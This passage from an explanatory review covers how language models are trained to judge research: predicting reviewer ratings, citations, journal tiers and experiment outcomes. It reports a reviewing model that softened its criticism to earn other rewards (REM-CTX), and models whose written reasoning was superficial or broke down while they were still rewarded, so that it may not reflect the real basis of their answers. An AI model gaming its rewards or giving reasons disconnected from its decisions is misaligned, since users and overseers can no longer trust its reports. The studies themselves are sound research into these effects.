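They tested the model on 472 papers from ICLR 2025, a year they kept out of the training data. Reinforcement learning raised the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human averages from 0.34 to 0.63, where 1 means the same order. When comparing two papers, however, the model put them in the same order as the human reviewers 57.9% of the time, on a measure that usually counts a tie as a mistake, while an earlier system, DeepReviewer, did so 63.9% of the time. Another language model graded the written reviews and gave higher marks after reinforcement learning on all seven of its criteria, one of which was similarity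 to a plausible human review.

Matching the average rating is an achievement, but it only shows that the model's ratings resemble those of human reviewers, including any biases they share. Another language model graded the text, and neither measure involved an expert checking whether the criticisms were correct.

A good supporting argument is weak evidence that a model has good judgment, because the model can argue for a verdict that someone else supplies. In a small user study in *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (Lu, Qu and Gurevych, 2026), six people gave brief verdicts, such as that a paper's novelty was good, and a model wrote the supporting comments. The participants accepted 73% of the 81 comments without asking for changes.

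Rewards can also push a reviewing model away from judgment. In *REM-CTX*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026) rewarded a model equally for nine qualities of a review, including criticism, praise and discussion of methods. The model earned more if its comments agreed with notes it had received about the paper's figures and novelty. Criticism was the only one of the nine scores to fall during training. It tended to fall as praise and agreement with the novelty notes rose, so the model could gain more elsewhere than it lost by criticising less. The finished model had the highest total score of the seven systems compared, but Taechoyotin and Acuna calculated that total with the same measures they had used as rewards. The high total therefore shows that the training worked as designed, but not whether a researcher would learn more from the reviews.

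### Learning from rebuttals

Unlike ratings, a rebuttal gives evidence of what the authors could do about a criticism. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this evidence in *ActReview* to train a model to suggest revisions. They started with threads on 15,819 papers, split each review into single criticisms, and matched each criticism to the part of the rebuttal that answered it. This produced about 40,000 pairs.

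OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then rewrote each pair as a diagnosis and a set of suggestions, phrased as if the reviewer had thought of them from the start. In the padding example, the reviewer might have written only that the result looks unstable. The rebuttal reports ten further runs, so GPT-5.4 would rewrite the comment to request ten more runs and specify where to report them. The trained model receives passages from the paper but not the rebuttal, and has to produce the diagnosis and then the suggestions. People checked 500 of the rewritten examples and found 85% acceptable.

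After fine-tuning on these examples, the model went through reinforcement learning with a separate marking scheme for each criticism. GPT-5.4 wrote each scheme in advance from good answers and the model's typical failures. A scheme can therefore require a particular experiment or section of the paper, whereas a general one could only require the comment to be specific and constructive.

For the test, annotators selected 1,000 criticisms for which the rebuttal addressed the concern, contained a concrete action and, if the reviewer replied, remained convincing in that discussion. Human judges compared the system's output with that of other models on 200 of these cases. Counting ties as half, they preferred its suggestions to DeepReviewer's 72% of the time and to those of the much larger GPT-5.1 57% of the time. Its technical accuracy was about the same as GPT-5.1's. In a separate check of 175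 cases from newer papers, 28% of its outputs contained some technical error and 6% contained a severe one.

This test comes closer to measuring research judgment than agreement with ratings does, because the judges assessed whether a suggestion would help, whether or not it matched what a reviewer had written. There is also some evidence that the model learned to do more than reproduce rebuttals. In 50 cases where the authors' answer was incomplete, the model went beyond that answer or rejected it 66% of the time. However, nobody ran the suggested experiments to see whether they settled the question.

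The test also removes much of the difficulty of reviewing, because the model is told which kind of weakness to look for and doesn't have to decide which of a paper's many faults matters most. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark also excludes disputes about novelty, deep conceptual disagreements and flaws that no revision could repair. In those cases, good judgment would mean dropping the project, and a model trained on repairable flaws has little opportunity to learn when to do so.

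### Rewarding later citations

If reviewers are poor at recognising excellent work, one response is to keep their writing as training data but replace their verdicts. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tuned a model on human reviews, then rewarded it for ratings that matched a paper's later citations. The target rating is the citation count divided by five, capped at 10, so a paper with 30 citations has a target of 6. For that paper, a rating of 6 earns 10 points and a rating of 4 earns 6.4. If a paper has more than 150 citations, any rating of 7 or more earns a bonus of 4 points.

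The main test used the 1,000 most-cited of 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with citations, compared with 0.49 for the human reviewers' ratings. Among the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers, the correlations were 0.43 for the model and 0.18 for the reviewers. The reviewers' weaker correlation for accepted papers fits what Cortes and Lawrence found at NeurIPS.

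There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the advantage. Rasool and colleagues report fine-tuning on 20,861 papers, the size of their whole dataset, but also state that the model saw none of the 1,000 test papers during fine-tuning. Their correlation on a separate validation set was only 0.46. The human figures are also puzzling, because reviewers gave the most-cited tenth of the rejected papers an average score of 5.32 and the least-cited tenth 5.06, a very small difference for a correlation of 0.49.

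They also report that the model would have rescued 10.2% of the high-impact rejected papers by scoring them at least 7, compared with 1.8% for the human reviewers. But on average it rated the 1,000 test papers almost a point higher than the reviewers did, so some of that difference may come from leniency. Even if the results hold up, the new target still measures how papers are received, though by a whole field instead of a few reviewers.

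### From finished papers to earlier choices

The main objection to this training data is that reviewers assess finished papers, and it is easy to call a project well chosen once it has worked.

Many review comments are about decisions made before there were any results. Kargaran and colleagues found that the most frequent complaints about novelty were overlap with earlier work and lack of originality or of a clear contribution. For experiments, reviewers most often objected to weak comparison methods, too few datasets and missing ablations (tests that remove one component at a time). A careful colleague could have raised most of these points from a written plan.

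Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, provide a way to check this. They rebuilt 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026, keeping the hypothesis and planned experiments and removing the results. They labelled each proposal high or low using only the reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve machine learning researchers then judged 327 of the proposals, one researcher to each, without seeing the results or the reviewers' scores. The percentages that Ho and colleagues report imply these counts:

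| | Expert judged the plan sound | Expert judged the plan unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of the full paper scored soundness high | 69 | 50 |
| Reviewers of the full paper scored soundness low | 17 | 191 |

The experts and the reviewers agreed on 260 of the 327 proposals, a kappa of about 0.53. This is much higher than usual, partly because the benchmark leaves out papers with middling scores and papers whose reviewers disagreed. Still, the reviewers' scores for clear cases evidently contain a good deal of information about the plan. Low scores predicted the experts' judgments better than high scores did. Experts rejected 92% of the plans behind papers with low scores, but also 42% of the plans behind papers with high ones. The results or details in the full paper may have reassured its reviewers, or the experts may have been stricter.

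Language models erred in the other direction. Ho and colleagues had 12 of them, including GPT-5.4 and other leading models of early 2026, judge all 1,099 proposals. On average, the models approved 92% of the proposals with high labels and 74% of those with low ones. When the instructions told them to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, approval fell to 36% for the high group and 20% for the low group. The gap was 18 percentage points with the first instructions and 16 with the second, so the stricter wording reduced approvals without making the models better at telling good proposals from bad.

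Replacing the reviewers' labels with the experts' judgments hardly changed the result. On the 327 proposals, the models approved 65% of the plans the experts rejected. GPT-5.4 did best with the standard instructions, approving 75% of the high group and 35% of the low group across the full benchmark. It had trouble with subtler flaws but was very good at spotting gross errors. When the researchers inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 of the high-rated proposals, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

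These were general models, not specifically trained on the soundness labels. Their pretraining text may well have included many of the same public reviews, but if so, that exposure was not enough. Gong and colleagues' results from fine-tuning on journal tiers suggest that training on the labels could help, though nobody has shown this for soundness.

The reply to the objection is thus fairly strong for the design of experiments but weaker for the choice of problem. The contribution score is the closest thing to a label for that choice, and it follows the overall rating more closely than the soundness score does. But reviewers give it after they have seen the results. If a reviewer writes that the padding effect is too small to matter, the team could not have known that when it chose the puzzle.

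Reviewers also consider one project at a time. Reviewers of the padding study don't know that the team could have spent the year on a new training method, so they don't compare the two. A model could approximate the comparison by learning from thousands of papers which kinds of questions earn high contribution scores, but only finished and submitted projects have scores.

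## Citations and publication decisions

Citation counts and journal rankings cover millions of papers and, unlike a single review, place many projects on a common scale. Authors choose which earlier papers to cite, and editors of selective journals choose a few submissions over many others. These records are therefore more directly relevant to the padding team's first decision, picking one project over another.

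### What a citation shows

A citation shows only that a later author mentioned a paper. Suppose three papers cite the padding study. One lists it among a dozen works on why models struggle with long problems. Another reuses its script to build a new test. The third compares the padding effect with a larger effect that it reports. The study gains three citations, but only the second paper builds on its work.

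Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, measured how common each use is in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Two trained annotators assigned each citation one of seven functions and noted whether a reader needs the cited work to understand the new paper's contribution.

| What the citation does | Number of citations | Share essential to the citing paper |
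|---|---|---|
| Gives background | 1,021 | 0% |
| Uses the earlier paper's data or methods | 365 | 98% |
| Compares or contrasts | 344 | 23% |
| Shows why the new work is needed | 98 | 7% |
| Names possible future work | 68 | 0% |
| Continues the authors' own earlier work | 51 | 90% |
| Extends the earlier paper's data or methods | 22 | 95% |

More than half of the citations only gave background, and about a quarter were essential. These proportions are approximate because the researchers searched for extra examples of three rare functions. Authors seldom cite a paper to criticise it, according to earlier research that Jurgens and colleagues mention, so a citation count contains little information about which results turned out to be wrong.

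A better label might count only the essential citations, but someone would have to separate them from the rest. Jurgens and colleagues trained a program to assign the seven citation functions, and its macro-F1 was 0.50. A current language model would probably do better.

They ran their program on 134,127 citations and found that citation habits had changed over the decades. In 1991, researchers working on parsing (working out the grammar of a sentence) compared their results with a scattered group of earlier papers, none of which received more than three such citations that year. By 2000, most compared their results with the same few papers. Once a paper becomes the standard comparison, later researchers have to cite it whatever they think of it, so its citation count keeps growing partly out of convention.

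### A model that predicts citations

Tong and colleagues used total citation counts, without separating citations by function. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, they paired those from the same subfield and a similar date. They kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of the larger count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but 100 and 80 are too close because the difference is only 20% of the larger count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

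From these pairs they trained the model described earlier, which they call Scientific Judge. It answers each question eight times, and training works out how far each answer's reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong) was above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If six of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, so training makes the right answers somewhat more likely and the wrong ones much less likely. If all eight answers agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about which paper to pick. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs the model gets right only some of the time.

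The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. These pairs were easier than most, because one paper had to have at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. The larger of the two main models was a version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Training raised its score from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training. It beat the trained model in computer science, 87.5% to 83.5%, but did worse in mathematics and physics.

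| Test of the 30-billion-parameter model | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

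A pair counts only if the model answers correctly in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25% and always picking the first paper would score zero. The smallest model in the study scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% afterwards, so much of its improvement probably came from learning to ignore the order of the papers.

The larger model may have improved partly for the same reason. Before training, it got 69.7% of pairs right in both orders, so its accuracy on single questions could have been anywhere from 69.7% to 84.9%, depending on how many of the other pairs it got right in one order. After training, the range is 82.7% to 91.4%. Because the ranges overlap, we can't tell from these scores alone how much of the 13-point rise came from better judgment of papers.

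Memory explains little of the result. The untrained Qwen3 model came out in July 2025, so it could not have seen the papers from September to December of that year or their citation counts, yet it did about as well on them as on the older ones.

The ICLR result looks strong partly because the comparisons were easy. Tong and colleagues removed papers whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence, then took papers from the top and bottom tenths of each year's ratings. The typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a 10-point scale. Most conference decisions are between papers with much closer ratings.

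General models do much worse when the papers are more alike. In a small informal test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all released in 2025, compared 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. They tried to predict the papers' order by citation velocity, the slope of a straight line fitted to a paper's total citations over its first 15 months. The models read only a short statement of each paper's core idea, and all three did about equally badly. Giving them 300- to 400-word summaries of the methods helped little.

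Gemini's ranking correlated at 0.525 with the true ranking when Gemini read the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results. No human researchers took the test, so the test does not show whether the models were worse than people. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 38 papers. But all the papers addressed the same narrow problem and had at least 20 citations each, so the models could not succeed by telling a popular subject from an obscure one, much as a researcher cannot when choosing between two experiments on the same question.

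### A model that proposes ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper, the model writes eight proposals for follow-up studies, each with a title and abstract. A smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, compares each proposal with the other seven, and the proposal's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

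One paper in the study argued that a common kind of reinforcement learning may not take a model beyond what it could already do. The trained model proposed a bonus for attempts that depart from a model's usual paths but still look promising. In its written reasoning, it also brainstormed a title and listed what an abstract must contain.

Three general models voted on which of two proposals would gain more citations. They preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's proposals to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from later months. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the win rates were 73.0% and 70.5%. Most of the improvement over 50% therefore needed no citation data, although the judge trained on citations added 8.5 and 12.5 percentage points.

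The voting models received the same question that the judge had answered during training. Their votes matched real citation counts on 84.4% of pairs of published papers, which is good evidence that they can judge finished work. But a proposal's abstract can promise any result. Training rewarded whatever made an abstract look likely to attract citations, and a confident promise might do that as well as a good experiment. Nobody carried out the proposals, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, so the win rates measure how much the proposals appealed to other language models.

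### Learning from journal tiers

Gong and colleagues used a label that was set at publication, the journal's tier. In management, they and other specialists sorted the journals into four tiers. In the other seven social sciences, experts nominated journals, and the researchers checked the nominations against citation data and published rankings. Each pitch was 120 to 150 words and did not name the journal.

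Each field had its own training set of 2,094 to 5,593 pitches and its own test set, with equal numbers from the four tiers. Training one of the smaller models on a field cost about $10.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
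| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Random guessing scores 25%. All 24 combinations of field and model improved with fine-tuning, by an average of 35 percentage points.

The models were compared with people only in management. There, 48 journal editors and editorial board members each rated eight pitches. Individually, they matched the journal's tier 36.2% of the time, and their majority vote matched it 41.6% of the time. A panel of 174 junior researchers reached 40.8% by majority vote. The best fine-tuned model scored 59.2%, and 11 leading general models averaged 31.1%.

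The comparison with the editors is less favourable to the model than it looks. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, and the majority score leaves out the 31 of 120 pitches with tied votes. More importantly, the survey asked the editors to rate the quality of the idea, whereas the model had learned from thousands of examples to predict a journal's tier. An editor who correctly rated an idea from a top journal as weak would be scored as wrong. The result therefore shows that the model is better at predicting where an idea was published, but not that it is a better judge of ideas.

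### Direct labels and written reasoning

Gong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason in writing before choosing a tier. The reward was 1 for the exact tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one, but only if the tier implied by the reasoning matched the final answer. This method scored 40.3% in management, compared with 55.0% to 59.2% for models fine-tuned to give the tier directly. In a separate comparison across all eight fields, GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% with extended reasoning and 32.3% without it.

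They interpret this as a sign that the knowledge is tacit. People also judge some things worse when they have to explain their judgments, and a model may learn a field's standards better from examples than by reasoning through to an answer. If so, the sceptics are right that researchers can't fully state their standards, but a model can still learn them.

However, the result may reflect this training setup more than judgment. Fine-tuning gives a model the correct label for every example, while reinforcement learning only scores the answers the model produces. Partial credit also made a middle tier the safer guess. If the four tiers are equally common, always answering "strong" averages 0.40, while always answering "exceptional" averages about 0.33.

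Tong and colleagues' citation judge learned well by reasoning in writing, but it had 720,341 training pairs and only two possible answers. They did not report how well the same models would do if trained directly on the answers. The two studies suggest that written reasoning can work for comparisons, but they don't show whether it is the best way to learn them.

### Why general models find citations easier

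GPT-5.4 nearly matched a specially trained model on citations, but leading general models were close to chance on journal tiers. The test format probably explains much of this difference. When shown pairs of management pitches, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the one from the higher tier 77.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 78.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model can rank pitches well and still fail the four-tier test. If it put all 120 management pitches in perfect order but called every one "strong", it would score 25%. Several models came close to giving every pitch the same rating. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest tier. The models were not told that the tiers were equal in size, and a model trained on many kinds of research might reasonably rate most published work as neither exceptional nor poor.

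The editors had a similar problem. They barely agreed on exact tiers (kappa 0.047), but agreed moderately (0.307) on a measure that gives credit for near misses. They seem to have shared a rough sense of which ideas were better but drawn the tier boundaries in different places.

Gong and colleagues argue that better instructions cannot close the gap. They tried three versions of the instructions on the general models, including one that named the journal lists for each tier, and none brought the models near the fine-tuned ones. This is good evidence that describing the tiers cannot replace thousands of labelled examples. But the examples may mostly teach the model where a field sets the boundaries between tiers, as GPT-4.1's smaller gain on paired pitches suggested earlier.

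The tests also differed in content. Abstracts usually report findings, which the pitches omit, and the main citation test excluded pairs of papers with similar citation counts. A paper with twice as many citations as another often has a broader subject or a more widely useful method, and a general model can recognise either from an abstract.

### Merit, topic, fashion and prestige

A model could predict either label from things unrelated to the quality of the research. Some topics attract more citations than others, some are briefly fashionable, and famous authors and journals attract attention to whatever they publish.

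The most serious concern about the journal model is that it could place many pitches by topic alone, because many of the journals specialise. In psychology, where the model was most accurate, the top tier contains four broad journals, two of which mainly publish reviews of earlier research. The second tier includes specialist journals on statistical methods and environmental psychology. The third includes journals on ageing, happiness and community psychology, and the fourth includes journals on religion and infant psychology.

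The economics results fit the same explanation. The model was right 97% of the time when it placed a pitch in the third tier and 91% of the time when it chose the fourth. Those two tiers include journals on economic history, health and agriculture. It was right 64% of the time when it chose the top tier, which consists of five general journals, and 48% of the time when it chose the second. If the model were mainly judging quality, there would be no obvious reason for it to be so much more accurate in the lower tiers.

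Gong and colleagues reply that if superficial cues were enough, models without fine-tuning would score well above chance. This reply is weak because the link between a subject and a tier depends on which journals the researchers put in each tier, and a model can learn that only from the labels. The researchers also shortened the management pitches to 40 to 60 words. GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, although a smaller model dropped from 57.5% to 33.3%. Shortening the pitches removes much of the framing but keeps the research question, which still reveals the subject.

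Their test across fields is more informative. GPT-4.1, trained only on management, averaged 37.9% accuracy on the other seven fields, where management's topics are of little use. The three smaller models averaged 32% to 33%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no such training, averaged 34.3% across all eight fields. GPT-4.1 may have learned some general sense of what makes an idea promising, but most of the accuracy in each field came from training on that field.

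The citation study has better controls for topic. Tong and colleagues built 245 pairs of papers whose titles and abstracts were similar in meaning, as measured by a program that turns text into vectors. In another 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. Training improved the Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these two tests, compared with 13.0 to 19.2 points on the main test. Some of the gain on the main test may therefore have come from differences in topic or author, but a good part of it remained with these controls.

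They also trained judges on computer science papers alone. The 30-billion-parameter model still improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%, and in mathematics, from 79.9% to 83.3%. Knowing which computer science topics are popular would hardly help in those fields. The model may have learned to recognise something that attracts citations in any field, such as a method that others can reuse, or it may have become more consistent when the order of the papers was swapped. Training on all fields raised the physics score to 81.2% and the mathematics score to 89.7%, which suggests that much of the judge's skill is specific to each field, although this training also used nearly ten times as much data.

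Fashion is harder to rule out. Tong and colleagues counted the citations of the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the newest had been out for about seven months. Citation counts that early mostly reflect what researchers are interested in now, and Tong and colleagues accept that some important papers gain few citations at first. Their judge also predicted online attention almost as well as it predicted reviewers' ratings. The attention score combines mentions in news, social media, blogs, patents and policy documents. They present this result as evidence that the judge's judgment carries over to other measures of a community's response, but it could equally mean that the judge identifies work that people will talk about.

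Gong and colleagues tested how long a field's preferences last. They trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles published after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. It rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional, which the researchers attribute to rising standards at top journals. The older training set was also smaller, so the age of the data did not cause all of the drop. Much of what the model learned still applied at least five years later. Most fashions don't last that long, but what it learned could still reflect stable preferences for certain topics.

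The professor test helps control for prestige because both papers in a pair share at least one established author. But their other authors may differ, and neither control matches the papers' journals, so neither answers Gong and colleagues' objection that a prestigious journal brings a paper extra citations. Even a judge that never sees the journal's name can learn to recognise the kind of paper such journals publish.

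Using journal tiers avoids the wait for citations, but it makes prestige the label. Every article in a journal gets the same tier, so the training data doesn't show which articles in a strong journal are weak. Gong and colleagues treat this as noise that limits the accuracy any model can reach. A good idea may end up in a minor journal because its authors carried it out badly, and a model can't see that from the pitch. Random noise of this kind would mostly average out over thousands of examples, but a lasting preference among top journals for certain subjects would not.

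They recommend their models only for sorting submissions, with people reviewing the uncertain cases. The models' confidence is useful for this, since their most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6% of the time on average. However, a model may be most confident when an idea's subject indicates the journal. An editor who relied on that confidence would then decide most quickly on ideas whose subject matched a tier, and a good idea on an unfashionable subject could be among the first rejected.

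## Reported results and forecasts of which idea will work

Results tables record how well a method performed, unlike citations and journal tiers, which reflect how a paper was received. Suppose the padding team had chosen the new training method instead and compared it with an older one on four mathematics tests. If the new method scored higher on three of them, it would win, even if reviewers found the idea dull and nobody cited the paper. Leaderboards also record performance, publicly ranking the scores that many teams submit for a single test.

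An outcome label records which of two methods scored higher, which is narrower than what a citation count measures. It doesn't show whether the score was worth improving, so it is most useful once a team has picked its problem and has to decide which approach to try first.

### Predicting results in neuroscience

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early test of such forecasts. Its main set contains 200 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts from 2023. For each one, a neuroscientist wrote a second version that changed the main result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions, but kept the background and methods. The task is to pick the real abstract from each pair.

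The models did not answer in words. The researchers calculated each version's perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, and took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. When the researchers counted only answers from the fifth of experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about each item, human accuracy rose to 66.2%. Further training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers raised one model's accuracy by 3 percentage points.

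Memorization probably does not explain why the models beat the experts. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online as preprints, and a small model trained from scratch without the test items also beat the experts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the changed result, so they were also using the background and methods.

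It is less clear what the models had learned. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, so a model can succeed without reading anything like a human does. Authors also write abstracts after they know the results, so the way they describe the background may hint at what they found, and someone planning an experiment wouldn't have those hints.

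Accuracy is much lower on *SciPredict*, a set of 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models scored 14% to 26%, and human experts about 20%. The scores are not directly comparable because the two tests use different kinds of question, but a model that does well on BrainBench cannot necessarily forecast experiments in general.

### How a published comparison becomes a training example

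Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, considered BrainBench too easy and set a task closer to a real research choice. A model reads about two competing ideas and predicts which will perform better. They built the examples from AI conference papers in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the research goal, the competing methods and their scores from a paper. The goal might be to get the highest success rate on three tests of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety training.
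2. The language model summarises each method without mentioning any results. Papers often describe older methods briefly and sometimes unfairly, so it summarises an older method from the paper that the authors cite for it.
3. The researchers pair methods only if they appear in the same paper, because two papers may use different data or settings.
4. The method that wins on more of the tests becomes the correct answer. The researchers drop ties and pairs with fewer than three tests.

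This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers over four rounds, and the share of labels they found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which has a knowledge cutoff of 1 June 2024. To prevent leakage, they included at least one idea published after that date in every test pair and limited their system's search for related papers to those published before it. The system writes a query, summarises what it finds in relation to the two ideas, discards irrelevant papers and repeats until it has enough.

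The search helped only when the system read full papers. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42.0% with no search, 38.8% with summaries based on abstracts and 53.0% with summaries based on full papers. The useful evidence seems to be in the detailed comparisons and ablations, which abstracts leave out.

### Forecasts by the fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning on the 6,000 past results raised GPT-4.1's score on the full test from 51.9% to 77.0%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5's score only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so a model also needs the ability or background knowledge to make use of those results.

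The untrained models tested by Wen and colleagues did better than random guessing, although the paper describes them as no better. Like Tong and colleagues, Wen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. Some of the improvement after training may likewise have come from learning to ignore the order of the ideas.

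The researchers also recruited 25 specialists in natural language processing and gave each pair to five of them, who spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, luck could explain much of the difference. Picking the most accurate specialist on each topic after the fact would have given 27 correct answers.

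The specialists agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance. Their individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, while five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time. If experts disagree this much about which method will work, the test is hard for anyone who has only a summary of each idea.

The 63.6% figure comes from a further test on ideas that had not appeared online. An earlier study had collected 35 ideas for better ways to prompt language models, half from an AI system and half from researchers, and experts had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Wen and colleagues compared each idea with its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on, and had 33 pairs after removing ties.

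The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. The test also covers one narrow topic and never compares two new ideas with each other. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the baseline won. If it won often, a system could have scored well just by doubting new ideas.

### Whether written reasoning improves the forecasts

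With leaderboard results, researchers can ask the more specific question of which of two ideas does better on a particular test. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 leaderboards on the website Papers with Code. They trained much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, and scored them with the two ideas presented in both orders.

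Qwen3 scored 77.1% on the test after fine-tuning on the correct answers alone, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. Qwen3 scored 70.9% on pairs whose results were close and about 85% on those with larger gaps. No idea appeared in both the training and test data, but the two sets were not separated by year, so the model could have learned which kinds of method did well in a given period. Some of the papers may also have been in Qwen3's pretraining data.

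Mule and colleagues also trained versions to reason in writing before answering. They first fine-tuned some versions on papers' explanations of why one method had beaten another, which they had for only 170 pairs, and another version on explanations GPT-5 wrote for 1,369 pairs. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers and, to a lesser degree, the right format. They also tested these versions on two outside sets, one from leaderboards in other areas, such as speech synthesis, and one from Wen and colleagues. The version fine-tuned on GPT-5's explanations did worse on all three tests than the versions fine-tuned on explanations from papers.

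| Training of Qwen3 | Main test (869 pairs) | Other areas, 2024 onward (705 pairs) | Pairs from Wen and colleagues (1,750 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reasoning in writing | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Answers only | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Explanations from papers, then reinforcement learning; reasoning stayed coherent | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| Explanations from papers, then a different form of reinforcement learning; reasoning became brief and superficial | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
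| Reinforcement learning alone; reasoning broke down | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |

Written reasoning seems to add little accuracy. The version that kept writing coherent arguments did worse than answer-only training on two of the three tests. The version that did best on both outside tests often gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. The version trained by reinforcement learning alone stopped reasoning partway through training and was still rewarded for its answers. Reinforcement learning may help a model with unfamiliar pairs, but the model's written arguments do not appear to be the cause.

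Wen and colleagues found something similar. GPT-4.1 scored about 48% after they fine-tuned it on its own written reasoning, even though they had kept only reasoning that led to the right answer. A researcher can at least check a written argument, but it may not be the real basis for the forecast.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Newer general models can forecast some outcomes without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had AI models propose changes to working programs for eight data science competitions, then ran the changes. Five models predicted the new score from the task, the program with its current score, and the proposed change.

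Across 269 changes, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen 82% of the time, and Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models, did so 69% of the time. The models were worse at predicting the size of the change. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half the variation in the actual results (R² = 0.49), and all five models underestimated large changes. The three strongest models did worse when they saw a description of the idea but not the code.

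A forecast matters more if it changes which experiments someone runs. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested this use of forecasts with an AI agent that repeatedly writes a program, trains a model with it and tries to improve on the best result so far. Because the agent can write programs much faster than it can run them, it writes 15 candidates at each step. A preference model compares them in a knockout tournament, and only the winner gets a full run.

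The preference model is a pretrained model with no further training for this task. It reads each candidate's plan and code, along with earlier programs and their scores. In the main experiment, one 27-billion-parameter Qwen model both wrote the candidates and chose between them.

The agent had 24 hours on one processor for each of 20 machine learning tasks. On a scale where 0 is the worst score any agent had achieved and 1 is the best published result, it averaged 0.684 when it picked candidates at random, 0.711 when the preference model chose by reading them, and 0.729 when the model could also run pilot experiments for up to five minutes before choosing, for example by training on part of the data.

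To estimate the most that better choices could achieve, Foster and colleagues ran every candidate and kept the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra runs against the agent. This gave 0.748. Reading alone therefore achieved about 42% of the possible gain, and pilots raised this to about 70%.

The second gain is less certain than the first. Each version had about a 59% chance of beating the original agent on a randomly chosen task, so the main experiment does not clearly show that pilots are better than reading. Pilots also used up some of the 24 hours. The agent took 15.5 hours to reach 0.684 with pilots and 14.9 hours with reading alone.

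A separate test of 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs gives stronger evidence. The correct answer for each pair is the program that led to the better final result after further changes, and random guessing scores 50%.

| How the model judged each pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, reading only | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading only | 67.4% |
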